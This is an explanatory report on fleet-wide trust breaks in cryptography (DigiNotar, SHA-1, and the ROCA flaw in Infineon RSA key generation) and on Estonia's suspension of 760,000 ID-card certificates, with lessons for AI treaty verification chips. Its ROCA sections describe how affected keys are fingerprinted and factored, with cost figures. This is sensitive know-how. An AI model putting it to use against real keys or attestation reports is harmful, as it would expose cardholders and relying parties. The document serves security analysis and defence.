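# Fleet-wide trust breaks in civilian cryptography and their lessons for treaty verification hardware

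## Shared trust, how it breaks, and how the response is timed

A fleet-wide trust break is a discovery that makes the assurances of a whole fleet unreliable at once, whether or not anyone has exploited it yet. A fleet is all the deployed devices, keys or certificates that share one design, library, issuer or algorithm, such as every identity card built around the same chip or every website certificate from the same company. Civilian cryptography has had a number of these breaks. A flaw in one chip maker's code undermined Estonia's national identity cards in 2017, an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar in 2011, and the web took more than a decade to stop using an ageing algorithm called SHA-1. Each time, people had to find the flaw, decide whom to tell, stop relying on the affected items and replace them. The dates of those steps are some of the best evidence on how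 a similar failure might unfold in hardware built to verify international agreements on AI.

### What a browser checks

When a browser connects to a bank's website for the first time, it has to determine whether the machine that answers belongs to the bank.

The basic tool is a key pair, two mathematically linked large numbers that the bank's software generates together. The bank keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. It uses the private key to sign a piece of data, which means computing a value that nobody without that key could feasibly produce but anyone with the public key can check. No computer should be able to work out the private key from the public one, and everything below depends on that.

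Signing software runs a document through a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length (commonly 256 bits), and then signs that value. There are more possible inputs than values, so some inputs must share a value. Two such inputs are called a hash collision, and a signature on one passes as a signature on the other, so security depends on nobody being able to find a collision. If a hash function has an n-bit output and no weaknesses, finding one takes about 2^(n/2) attempts. For 256 bits that is 2^128, which is infeasible, but a function with a weakness can require far fewer attempts.

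The browser also needs a certificate to know whose public key it has received. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a public key to a person, website or device. *PKI and eIDAS* (Preneel, 2025) lists the usual contents: the owner's name, a serial number, start and end dates, a pointer to the list of cancelled certificates, the public key itself, and the issuer's name and signature. Software and services accept certificates signed by the issuer, an organisation called a certificate authority (CA).

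The bank's server sends its certificate, usually along with a second one in which a higher CA certifies the key of the CA that signed the first. The browser checks each signature with the key one level up until it reaches a key it already holds. These chains are needed because a user's software starts out with only a limited number of CA keys (Cooper 2008, *RFC 5280*, the internet standard for certificates). Those keys make up the root store, the list of certificate authorities that a browser or operating system trusts. Before loading the page, the browser also compares the name in the certificate with the address, checks the dates, and has the server prove that it holds the private key. A customer who then types in a password is a relying party, the general term for anyone who acts on a certificate, signature or device report made by someone else.

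By default, any CA in the root store can certify a key for any website, because limits on the names a CA may certify are optional. Preneel counts about 650 CA certificates in browsers and notes that a user in effect trusts all of those CAs. Preneel's slides also give 650 as the finding of a 2010 survey, next to an industry count of only 65 main ones, so the figure is better read as an order of magnitude. The companies that make browsers and operating systems control which CAs are in the root store. CAs and browser makers write common rules in a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum, but its *Latest Baseline Requirements* state that the rules are not mandatory until the software makers adopt and enforce them.

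### The same chain inside a chip

In remote attestation, a device signs a report about its own identity and software, and a distant party checks it. The chain is the same as the website's, with a chip maker in place of the CA. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) sets out the general architecture. During manufacture, the chip either generates a private key or receives one from outside, and the maker signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the device starts, code in read-only memory measures the next piece of software (typically by hashing it) before running it, that piece does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. To produce a report, the device signs the measurements together with an unpredictable number that the distant party has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. A verifier then checks the signatures up to the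 maker's key, compares the measurements with known good values and gives the relying party a verdict.

An attesting chip has to keep its key secret, as a website does, but it also has to keep the measuring code out of reach of the software being measured. If either protection fails, an attacker can get a false report with a valid signature.

Birkholz and colleagues state that a verifier that stores the maker's key will accept any device the maker endorses. It can instead store the keys of individual devices and trust only those, though this gets unwieldy with large numbers. Narrowing the trust this way helps against a stranger's device but not against a design flaw, since the trusted devices all have it too.

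Designers of AI agreements care about this because many of their proposals rely on attestation by chips of a few designs. These chips would be one kind of verification hardware, which also includes sensors, seals and any other device whose reports let parties to an agreement check each other's compliance. One flaw could, in a single day, leave the parties with no basis for trusting reports from a large part of the world's declared AI computing power. A party also could not tell from the reports alone whether the other side had known of the flaw for a year and exploited it.

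### Where the common flaw sits

Makers copy one design for a chip, key generator or signature algorithm into millions of items instead of designing a new one for each user. They do this because copying is cheap, and because a design that many experts have examined is usually safer than a private one. However, a flaw is then repeated in every copy. It can enter at four places, and the place largely determines what a repair involves.

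**Weak key generation.** A key pair is only as secure as the random choice behind it. If a generator that should pick among 2^128 possibilities really picks among 2^20, about a million, an attacker can compute the whole set and look for a match. A generator can also leave a mathematical pattern in its keys that shortens the search. Each key is then weak, even though the owners' keys all differ and their certificates are genuine. Because public keys are public, once someone has worked out a test for the weakness, both defenders and attackers can often identify weak keys without touching a device.

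**When an issuer is compromised**, the website owners' keys are still safe, but an intruder who can use the CA's private key can issue certificates that the owners never requested. These are hard to tell from genuine ones. *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's report on DigiNotar (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), could not rule out rogue certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. The report concluded that nobody could rely any longer on any certificate from the affected authorities, even though most were genuine.

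**An ageing algorithm.** An algorithm weakens gradually as computers get faster and mathematicians find shortcuts, so there is no obvious date on which it fails. Attacks go from impossible to expensive to affordable, and every device that uses the algorithm is equally affected. Somebody has to pick an end date, and people with old equipment will argue for a later one. How hard the change is depends on crypto-agility, the ability of a deployed system to change its cryptographic algorithm without being replaced. A browser gets a new algorithm in an update, but a terminal with the old one fixed in its circuits may have to be replaced by a technician.

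Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key even if the algorithm is strong and the maker was careful. Birkholz and colleagues mention attacks that highly protected chips need to withstand, including opening the package, disturbing the power supply or the clock, and inferring secrets from power use. Breaking one device can be enough to deceive relying parties everywhere, because a verifier that accepts all of a maker's devices will accept reports forged with the extracted key until someone blocks it. The same method usually works on other units too. A software update can fix some of these flaws, but a fault in the silicon remains until someone replaces the chip.

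The categories overlap a little. For example, a weak key generator built into a chip is a key-generation flaw, but it has some of the repair problems of broken hardware. This is roughly what happened in Estonia.

### What a block does to honest users

Nearly everyone who holds an affected key or certificate has done nothing wrong, and the available responses treat these people quite differently.

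Suspension is a block on a certificate that can be lifted after repair. *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), the European Union's law on electronic signatures, lets member states provide for suspension if the certificate loses its validity for that period and anyone looking up its status can see that it is suspended. The web does not have this option because the CA/Browser Forum's rules forbid CAs to list a certificate as suspended.

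Revocation is the permanent cancellation of a certificate before it expires. The EU regulation's article on *Qualified certificates for electronic signatures* rules out reversing it under any circumstances. An honest holder must get a new certificate in time, or the website or signature stops working. The CA/Browser Forum once required CAs to revoke within 24 hours for any of 15 reasons. Its *Ballot SC6 version 3* (2018) loosened this rule because, in cases with no immediate threat of misuse, the deadline could do undue harm to holders unable to replace a certificate that fast. The current rules keep the 24-hour deadline for the worst cases and allow up to five days for others. For weak keys, the CA has 24 hours if a proven method easily computes the private key from the public one, and up to five days if there is clear evidence only that the method of generating the key was flawed.

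Revocation also takes time to reach the people it should protect. Traditionally, the CA publishes a signed list of cancelled certificates at intervals, so Cooper notes that news of a revocation may take up to an hour, a day or a week to arrive reliably. Online checks are faster, but Preneel warns that a browser that gets no answer carries on as if nothing had happened. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the answer.

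Distrusting an issuer means removing it from root stores, which invalidates everything it has signed or will sign. All the issuer's customers lose their certificates at once, even if their own keys are sound, and have to find another CA. A browser maker can do the same to an intermediate certificate. Mozilla's *Banned Revocation Reasons* explains that when Mozilla adds a revoked intermediate certificate to its central blocklist, every certificate signed with that intermediate's key also counts as revoked. Preneel considers revoking a root certificate very hard, if not impossible, because it takes something like a browser patch. Phones that no longer get updates continue to accept a distrusted issuer.

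Re-keying fixes a weak or compromised key by replacing it. The holder generates a new key pair and gets a certificate for it. Entrust's *Certificate Re Key*, one CA's statement of its practice, advises this whenever a private key is compromised. Renewal is no substitute, because a renewed certificate, as Red Hat's *Configuring Profiles to Enable Renewal* describes it, has the same public key and a later expiry date. Renewing the certificate for a weak key therefore gives an attacker more time to exploit it. When a CA replaces its own signing key, it needs to reissue everything it signed with the old one.

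The order of re-keying and blocking matters a lot to honest users. If they re-key before the block, they notice almost nothing, but attackers can keep working until the block takes effect. If the block comes first, attackers lose that time, but honest users are cut off until they re-key. Re-keying can also be harder for devices than for websites. A website's owner can get a new certificate by proving control of the site again, but a chip whose only proof of identity was the key now in doubt may have to go back to someone who can examine it physically.

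### Eight dates

Software security already has terms for timing a response. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, compares three older models and lists six events: the vendor becomes aware, a fix is ready, the fix is in place, the public becomes aware, a method of attack is public, and somebody observes an attack. This list suits a program that its owner can patch, but it omits the relying party, who may stand to lose the most in a trust break and often owns nothing that needs patching. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also omits the relying party, dividing the work among finder, reporter, vendor, coordinator and deployer. Timing a trust break therefore requires a somewhat different list of events.

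| Milestone | What has happened by this date | Nearest event in CERT/CC's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw introduced | The weak code, chip or algorithm has entered use, or the intruder has entered the issuer's network | Assumed, not timed |
| Discovered | A named person or body has found the flaw | Assumed, not timed |
| Vendor told | The maker or issuer knows | Vendor awareness |
| Relying parties told | Those who act on the certificates or reports know, perhaps in confidence | None |
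| Public told | Anyone can know | Public awareness |
| Use blocked | A suspension, revocation or distrust has taken effect | None |
| Most of the fleet repaired | More than half of the affected items have sound keys, software or hardware | Fix deployed |
| Old trust withdrawn | Relying parties' software no longer accepts the old keys, issuer or algorithm at all | None |

The detection-to-remediation timeline runs from the first discovery of the flaw to the repair or retirement of the last affected item. Exposure begins when the flaw is introduced, often years before discovery. Between "vendor told" and "public told" there may be an embargo, a period in which the finders and the vendor agree to keep the flaw from the public. It matters to relying parties whether they learn of the flaw during the embargo or only when it ends, and practice varies considerably.

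The dates need not follow the table's order. CERT/CC points out that a vendor who also runs the system can fix it before the public hears of the flaw. Some rows fit some causes badly. An ageing algorithm, for example, has no vendor to tell in the ordinary sense, and its "flaw introduced" date is the day people started using it.

The word "detected" causes the most trouble because it doesn't specify who detected the breach. DigiNotar detected its breach on 19 July 2011. The public learned of it on 28 August, when someone posted a rogue certificate for Google's domains that an attacker had been using for weeks. The time to any later step is therefore 40 days longer when measured from the company's detection than from the public's. Both measurements are correct, but a comparison between cases is valid only if it uses the same one for every case.

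The intruder had known all along, and attackers have every reason to keep quiet. CERT/CC leaves "an exploit exists" out of its model because outsiders nearly always have to infer it afterwards, from a published method or an observed attack. A recorded date of discovery is therefore the date on which someone who later disclosed the flaw found it, and someone else may have found it earlier.

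## The ROCA flaw in Infineon's RSA key generation (2012–2017)

In January 2017, researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, with colleagues in Britain and Italy, worked out how to take a public key generated by an Infineon chip and compute the matching private key from it alone. The faulty code from Infineon, a German company and one of the three largest makers of secure chips, had been in use since 2012 at the latest in identity cards, laptops and security tokens. Many of these products had passed independent security evaluations. The researchers named the flaw ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack", after the mathematical method they had adapted.

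### How a card makes an RSA key

RSA is one of the oldest and most widely used kinds of public-key cryptography. To make an RSA key, a device chooses two large secret primes, p and q, and multiplies them to get N = p·q. The public key consists of N and an exponent e, which is nearly always 65,537. The private key is another exponent, d, chosen so that e·d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p−1)(q−1). Anyone who knows p and q can compute d, so the key is secure only if nobody can recover p and q from N. In the talk *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited*, Švenda (2025), one of ROCA's discoverers, estimated that factoring a 2048-bit N made from random primes would take about 6.4 × 10^15 processor-years.

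Finding the primes is the slow part. The usual method is to pick a random odd number of the right size, test whether it is prime, and try nearby or fresh numbers until one passes. Only about one number in 710 is prime at 1024 bits, so a search takes hundreds of tests on average. A laptop does this quickly, but a smartcard's tiny processor is much slower. In an earlier study of key generation, *The Million-Key Question*, Švenda, Nemec and colleagues (2016) typically needed two to three weeks to generate a million 512-bit key pairs on one card, or more than a second per pair. Those keys are far too short for serious use, and longer ones take longer.

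Card designers therefore look for ways to skip candidates that cannot be prime. Bernstein and Lange (2017) give a small example in *Reconstructing ROCA*. Among any 210 consecutive numbers (210 = 2·3·5·7), only 48 are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. A device that draws its candidates only from those 48 avoids 77% of the work without losing any usable primes. Extending the method to more small primes saves more time. The method is sound in principle, and in 2006 Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published a version for smartcards that loses only about half a bit of randomness.

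Infineon's library did something simpler. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that all its primes have the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of the first n primes, "mod M" means the remainder after division by M, and k and a are integers that vary from prime to prime. No power of 65,537 shares a factor with M, so no candidate is divisible by any of the first n primes. However, the powers of 65,537 produce only a tiny share of the remainders that a prime could leave. Joye and Paillier's generator avoids this problem by multiplying the power by a new random starting value each time, but Infineon's library left that value out.

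For a 512-bit key, M is the product of the first 39 primes (2·3·5·…·167) and has 219 bits. Each prime has 256 bits, so only 37 are left for k. The exponent a adds another 62. The prime therefore has 99 bits of entropy, or about 2^99 possible values, compared with 2^256 for a freely chosen number of that size. The same arithmetic gives about 309 bits for the 1024-bit primes in a 2048-bit key.

Even with the reduced randomness, an attacker had to exploit the pattern to break a key, because 2^99 possibilities are too many to search, let alone 2^309. The flaw was in the library, not the chip's random number generator, so it affected every RSA key the library generated, however good the random numbers were. By contrast, another group had broken some Taiwanese citizens' cards in 2013 because a manufacturing defect spoiled the random numbers in part of the production.

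### Recognising an affected key

M = 210 gives a small example of the pattern. Dividing 65,537 by 210 leaves 17, so the powers of 65,537 leave the same remainders as the powers of 17. These are 1, 17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109 and 173, after which the sequence repeats. The powers therefore produce only 12 of the 48 remainders that share no prime factor with 210. A different constant would not have helped much. Bernstein and Lange point out that no number has more than 12 different powers modulo 210.

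If p leaves a remainder of 79, the same as 17^2, and q leaves 47, the same as 17^5, then their product N leaves the same remainder as 17^7, which is 143 and also on the list. The pattern in the secret primes therefore carries over to the public N. This generator cannot have produced an N that leaves a remainder of 11.

About one ordinary key in four would pass the toy test by chance. With the real M for 512-bit keys, the powers of 65,537 cover about 2^62 of 2^216 remainders, so the probability of a chance match falls to about 2^-154, and it is even lower for longer keys. The full test checks whether any exponent c exists for which 65537^c and N leave the same remainder modulo M. Finding such an exponent, called a discrete logarithm, is usually very hard, but because M is a product of small primes, the problem splits into many small ones that an ordinary laptop solves in microseconds. Nemec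 and colleagues ran the test without error on 3 million keys from Infineon's library and 1 million from OpenSSL, a widely used free cryptographic library.

Owners could therefore check a key without knowing which chip made it, and attackers could scan a public directory and use computing time only on the weak keys.

### From a pattern to a private key

In 1996 Don Coppersmith showed that anyone who knows half the bits of p can quickly compute the rest. Knowing the remainder r when p is divided by a number M works just as well, provided that M has more than a quarter as many bits as N. The attacker then needs only k in the equation p = k·M + r, and k is fairly small. The attacker writes down a polynomial whose value at k is a multiple of p. Because N is also a multiple of p, the attacker can build many more polynomials with the same property (in practice for a power of p) without knowing p.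 Lattice reduction then combines them into one whose value at k is too small to be any multiple except zero. This gives an ordinary equation that standard methods can solve for k.

An attacker who guessed the exponent a correctly could therefore find p, but this would take about 2^255 guesses for a 2048-bit key and 2^61 even for a 512-bit one. Nemec and colleagues avoided this problem by noticing that M is much bigger than Coppersmith's method needs. For a 2048-bit key, M has 971 bits, but the method only needs more than 512. Their attack replaces M with a smaller number M′, as follows.

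1. The attacker makes M′ by dropping some of the primes from M. Since M′ divides M, the remainder of p modulo M′ is still a power of 65,537, and the primes keep their special form.
2. There are now fewer different powers to try. In the toy case, dropping 7 turns 210 into 30, and the powers of 17 modulo 30 are just 1, 17, 19 and 23. Twelve guesses become four. The number of powers is the least common multiple of the cycle lengths for the individual primes (2 for the prime 3, 4 for 5, 6 for 7), so it pays to drop primes that bring in a new factor. For 512-bit keys, dropping the prime 167 shortens M by about 7 bits and divides the number of guesses by 83.
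3. The attacker stops before M′ gets too small. Each run of Coppersmith's method takes longer as M′ approaches the quarter-length limit, so the best M′ balances fewer guesses against slower ones. Finding it is a one-off job for each key length.
4. For each remaining guess, the attacker runs Coppersmith's method and checks whether the resulting number divides N. Both primes have the same form, and the discrete logarithm from the fingerprint test gives the sum of their exponents, so searching half the range is enough to find one of them.

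For 2048-bit keys the best M′ has about 552 bits. The number of guesses drops from 2^255 to 2^34, or about 21 billion, and each takes a fifth of a second.

### What an attack cost

Nemec and colleagues give the following worst-case figures. The times are for a single core of a 2014 server processor, and the prices are for rented Amazon machines. Breaking an average key takes half the time and costs half as much.

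| Key length | Bits in M | Bits the method needs | Guesses | Time on one core | Rental cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 219 | 128 | 2^19 | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 | 475 | 256 | 2^29 | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2048 | 971 | 512 | 2^34 | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 | 971 | 768 | 2^99 | 2.84 × 10^25 years | $8.13 × 10^27 |
| 4096 | 1,962 | 1,024 | 2^55 | 1.28 × 10^9 years | $3.66 × 10^11 |

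The guesses are independent, so a thousand cores finish about a thousand times faster than one. *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (Goodin, 2017) reported an average of nine days to break a 2048-bit key on rented machines.

The researchers broke several randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys. A randomly chosen 2048-bit key could have taken about a century of processor time, so they generated 137,000 keys of that size on an affected card, exported the private halves, and used these to pick the 24 keys that the search would reach soonest. The attack broke each of the 24 within a week. The 140.8-year figure is therefore an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, because the search time rises in proportion to the number of guesses.

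The $40,000 price is a less reliable guide to what a serious attacker would have paid. Nemec and colleagues estimated that someone with their own machines and many keys to break would spend $944 on electricity per 2048-bit key. Bernstein and Lange wrote a version of the attack that ran 5–25% faster and thought it could be improved further. Goodin also reported their suggestion that graphics cards might reduce the average energy cost to $2,000, which is odd because the original paper's electricity estimate was already lower. Either way, a criminal group could have afforded to break one important person's key, and an attacker with a large enough budget could have broken a whole country's keys.

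The table also shows that longer keys were not always safer. The library used the same M for all lengths from 1984 to 3936 bits. An attacker can discard over 40% of M at 2048 bits but very little at 3072 bits, so the number of guesses there stays enormous. For a 3936-bit key, the method needs 984 bits from M, which has only 971, so it does not work. At 3968 bits the library switched to a larger M, which makes a 4096-bit key easier to break than a 3072-bit one, although still far out of reach. Similarly, a 1280-bit key is harder to break than a 2048-bit one.

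CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the disclosure page of the Masaryk research group, listed three ranges of key length that were practical to break: 512 to 704, 992 to 1216 and 1984 to 2144 bits. These ranges include the most common key lengths. An owner who followed the standard advice to use a longer key, moving from 1280 to 2048 bits, could have ended up with one that was easier to break. Nemec and colleagues suggested 3072 or 3936 bits for people who had to use keys from the chip, but warned that such keys still had a reduced safety margin.

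### Where the library had spread

The researchers looked for the fingerprint wherever they could get hold of public keys.

| Use | Sample | Affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonian citizens' identity cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 keys (55%) |
| Cards of Estonia's foreign "e-residents" | 4,414 people | All |
| Laptops with a security chip | 41 models | 10 (24%) |
| Keys for PGP, an email encryption system | About 9 million keys | 2,892 keys |
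| Login keys of developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site | 4.7 million keys | 447 keys |
| Website certificates | More than 100 million | 15 keys |
| Certificate authorities that browsers trust | 173 roots, 1,869 intermediates | None |
| Bank payment cards | 13 cards, 6 with Infineon chips | None |

The flaw barely affected ordinary websites, because web servers mostly generate their keys with software such as OpenSSL. It mostly affected people who had made the effort to use dedicated secure hardware. For example, most of the vulnerable PGP keys seem to have come from the Yubikey 4, a security token. Nearly all of the 15 vulnerable website keys belonged to pages about remote control of industrial systems. Most of these 15 keys differed from Infineon's usual keys in their leading bits, so a second implementation of the same flawed method may exist.

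Passports and many identity cards had no public directory to search. The researchers inspected documents from three countries besides Estonia and found affected keys in those of one, Slovakia. CRoCS confirmed about 760,000 affected keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times larger. Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. The start date is also uncertain. Goodin reported that independent researchers had traced the weakness back to 2008 in IDPrime.NET cards, which Gemalto sold for staff logins.

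The laptop result is the closest to treaty hardware. The chips were Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which sit on a computer's motherboard, store keys and sign remote attestation reports. The manufacturer installs a permanent endorsement key in each TPM to prove that the chip is genuine. An attacker who factors this key can generate a new key outside the chip, sign it with the endorsement key, and have a distant party accept it as belonging to the chip. An attacker who factors the separate key that signs the reports can forge them directly. Both attacks require the public keys, which outsiders can see less easily for TPMs than for websites, but a party that collects attestation reports would normally have them.

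Whether a device could be repaired depended on where its code was stored. Most smartcards held it in read-only memory, which no update could change. Nemec and colleagues were also pessimistic about TPMs and expected organisations to have to replace whole laptops. But Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released software updates and guidance by the day of the public announcement, and CERT/CC's list of affected vendors records firmware updates for TPMs from Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The flaw affected only the generation of RSA keys, and the chips could use sound keys safely. CERT/CC therefore advised owners of devices they could not update to generate an RSA key elsewhere and load it onto the device, or to switch to elliptic-curve cryptography, a different kind of public-key system that the same chips handled correctly. Neither option works for an endorsement key that nobody can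 change.

Owners first had to find out whether they were affected, which they could not tell from the chip's name alone. The flaw was in a library that Infineon supplied for its chips, and some card makers used the chips without it. That may be why the six payment cards did not have the flaw. The US government's vulnerability database added to the confusion at first by listing the flaw only for TPMs, although most of Infineon's smartcards had it too.

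*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that reads security certificates and traces which products refer to which others. The tool linked 16 certified products directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16. A text search for the faulty library's version number on the official certification website had found only 32. A follow-up study, *Chain of trust* (2024), found that more than 10% of all certified products rely on the security functions of about a dozen chips. Its simulations of how flaws spread suggest that more events like ROCA are likely.

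### How evaluators missed it

Many of the affected products were certified under Common Criteria, an international evaluation system. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to examine the product against a written specification, and a national body, such as Germany's BSI or France's ANSSI, issues the certificate. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Infineon later said that the BSI had certified its prime-generation function and that no mathematical weakness was found during certification.

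The researchers who found the weakness had neither the source code nor the compiled program. For their 2016 study, they generated more than 60 million key pairs with 16 types of smartcard and 22 software libraries, then compared the statistics to see whether a public key reveals what software made it. Infineon's card stood out because its primes left unevenly distributed remainders when divided by small numbers. At the time, Švenda and colleagues concluded that the cases of reduced randomness they had found were not exploitable for practical factoring. They published in August 2016, and about five months later members of the same group found the attack.

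Every affected N leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, whereas N from a sound generator is equally likely to leave any remainder from 1 to 10. An evaluator who checked ten affected keys would have seen a pattern that a sound generator produces only about once in ten million times. Recognising that the uneven remainders were dangerous would have been much harder, as the 2016 study shows. But an evaluator could have asked Infineon to justify its unusual method, and Bernstein and Lange wondered whether the BSI ever did, or whether it accepted a faulty justification from Infineon.

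Nemec and colleagues put much of the blame on secrecy. Under Common Criteria, a product gets extra credit if its implementation would be hard for attackers to obtain, so vendors have good reason to keep their designs private. They conceded that secrecy may prevent some attackers from finding a flaw, but it also delays discovery by outsiders while the vendor keeps shipping faulty devices. In this case secrecy did not hide the flaw, since it was visible in every public key.

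Janovsky and colleagues raise a second problem: laboratories depend on fees from the vendors whose products they judge. They do not claim that this influenced Infineon's evaluation. They also found some evidence in favour of certification, since products evaluated at higher assurance levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.28). But they left smartcards out of that analysis because the public database listed only two distinct flaws for the whole category, so the finding is weak evidence about the products ROCA affected.

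Švenda thought certification had changed little by May 2025. The European Union had introduced EUCC, its own scheme based on Common Criteria, but he thought it made little difference. Detailed evaluation reports were still not public. Outside researchers could not get the design or source code of the card Estonia was then using, and could get sample cards only by signing a confidentiality agreement that barred them from publishing the results. He did think the free tools for testing devices and searching certificates had improved.

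Švenda also listed 26 publicly known breaks of security chips and cards since 1996 and who discovered them. Academics working on their own found 16, including ROCA, and independent security companies found five, including EUCLEAK, a 2024 flaw in another Infineon library. Evaluation laboratories are credited with two, both jointly with others. The list probably understates what laboratories catch, because they and the vendors can fix a problem before certification without disclosing it. Still, it suggests that once a certified chip is on the market, the public learns of its flaws mostly from outsiders.

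Nemec and colleagues proposed a more basic safeguard: having two or more independent implementations contribute to each key, so that a mistake in one would not be enough to compromise it. They acknowledged that this would require changes to existing protocols and would suit old systems badly. A new system, such as one for treaty verification, would not have that problem.

### The embargo and the public notice

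The researchers told Infineon on 1 February 2017, within days of the discovery, and agreed to wait eight months before going public. Infineon confirmed the flaw and took on notifying affected parties, and from May the researchers helped it and others assess the damage. In a statement quoted in Flaherty's *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*, the company described the finding as new mathematical methods that exploited its acceleration algorithm. That description is only partly fair, because the choice of M′ was new, but Coppersmith's method was two decades old and the literature already covered the case of a prime with a known remainder.

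Under an embargo like this, relying parties depend on the vendor and its customers to pass the warning on. On 20 June an affected Austrian health-service provider reported the problem through the EU's incident system for electronic identification, and the report went to all member states. The report, which Janovsky and colleagues later examined, named two card products and a company that had built its platform on Infineon's chips, but not Infineon. It referred to a weakness in a cryptographic library. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library. To link the report to those cards, an official would have had to work out which library the two Austrian products used and then look for every other chip that had it. The Estonian government did not realise that its cards were affected until about the end of August, about seven months after Infineon knew, and in November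 it suspended 760,000 of them.

Microsoft, Google and other vendors issued advisories about TPMs on 10 October. The researchers announced the flaw publicly on 16 October, 257 days after telling Infineon. They released the detection tool that day but held back the factoring method until the full paper came out on 30 October, to give people time to change their keys.

The delay achieved less than the researchers had hoped. Bernstein and Lange tried to see how much of the attack they could reconstruct from the announcement alone. They read the source code of the detection tool, which listed the permitted remainders for a series of small primes, and noticed that those for 37 (1, 10 and 26) are exactly the powers of 10 modulo 37. The paper's title, already public, included Coppersmith's name. They had the main ideas within a day, and within a week, working part-time, they sent the researchers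 a program that broke real Infineon keys faster than the original attack. Owners needed the detection tool to find out whether they were at risk, but it also revealed most of the attack to experts.

Bernstein and Lange also thought that the embargo had probably started too late to matter against the strongest attackers. The 2016 study had published the uneven remainders, and before that anyone with a few Infineon keys could have found them. Their best guess was that serious attackers had discovered the weakness years earlier and had been quietly using it. They inferred this from how visible the pattern was and cited no observed attack. An attacker who computes a private key from a public one never touches the victim's device, and signatures made with that key are indistinguishable from the owner's.

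## Estonia's suspension of 760,000 identity-card certificates (2017–2018)

Estonia relied on its identity card more than any other country with affected cards. The chip holds two private keys, each protected by its own PIN. Owners use one key to log in to banks, health records and government services, and the other to make signatures with the same legal force as handwritten ones. Valtna-Dvořák (2020), in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*, reports that about two-thirds of cardholders regularly use the card online and that some public services no longer had a paper version.

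Government agencies and companies shared responsibility for the card. The Police and Border Guard Board issued it and could suspend or revoke its certificates. The Information System Authority (RIA) was in charge of software and security. Gemalto made the cards, using Infineon chips from 16 October 2014. SK ID Solutions, the certificate authority (CA), signed the certificates.

### From the warning to the block

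The researchers' letter reached RIA on Wednesday 30 August 2017, 210 days after they had told Infineon. RIA's experts met the next day, worked through the weekend and knew by Monday morning how they would repair the cards. The government told the banks first, then told the public on Tuesday. Most of the main dates come from RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

| Date | Days since the letter | Event |
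| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 August 2017 | 0 | Researchers tell RIA |
| 5 September | 6 | Government tells the public; police close the public key directory |
| Mid-October | about 46 | Local elections go ahead with internet voting |
| 25 October | 56 | RIA releases the update software |
| 30 October | 61 | Researchers publish the full attack |
| 31 October | 62 | Mass updating begins |
| 3 November, midnight | 65 | Police suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards |
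| 8 December | 100 | About 330,000 cards have new certificates |
| 1 April 2018 | 214 | Permanent revocation of the remaining certificates |

Taimar Peterkop, RIA's director general, told the public on 5 September that the risk was theoretical and there was no evidence of misuse. RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) put the number of cards at almost 750,000 and confirmed that all remained valid.

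The police closed the key directory the same day. People had used it to send each other encrypted files, but an attacker could have used it to collect keys to break. Closing it made the weak keys harder to collect but, as the University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2021) points out, did not protect them. Anyone who had already copied the directory still had the keys, and anyone who had received a signed document had the signer's key, because the signer's certificate comes with the document.

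Some politicians wanted to postpone the local elections because about a third of Estonian voters vote online. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas backed the card, although his party was known for opposing internet voting. The election committee kept online voting because, as the e-Governance Academy's *How to manage massive but theoretical ID-card security risk?* explains, the authorities considered the risk extremely small. Valtna-Dvořák reports that online turnout was the highest in the country's history. The turnout is good evidence of public trust, but it shows little about whether anyone voted with a stolen key.

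On 28 September RIA published a timetable in *ID-cards affected by the security risk can be renewed from November* (2017). Owners would be able to renew their certificates from home in November and December, then only at police offices from January to March. Revocation would follow in April. RIA also warned that it would restrict the use of unrenewed cards as soon as remote renewal began.

Mass updating ran into technical problems immediately. By the evening of 2 November, nearly 40,000 people had updated their certificates, according to ERR News' *Government to suspend ID card certificates with security risk at midnight*. That day the cabinet met for more than five hours and agreed to the police's request to suspend the other cards the following night. That weekend, only about 35,000 people who needed the card for their work, such as doctors and justice officials, could update, according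 to a government statement on id.ee (2017), the card's official website. RIA's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated* (2017) reports that 120,000 people had updated by Monday, 92,000 of them remotely and 28,000 at police offices.

By the end of March 2018, owners had renewed 494,000 cards, which RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) puts at 95% of those in electronic use. The authorities then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. Most of these had not been used online for a year, but about 30,000 had. The date by which most cards had been renewed depends on whether the total includes cards that were not used electronically. By 8 December 2017, owners had renewed 327,000 cards, about 41% of all those affected but 63% of the roughly 520,000 used electronically.

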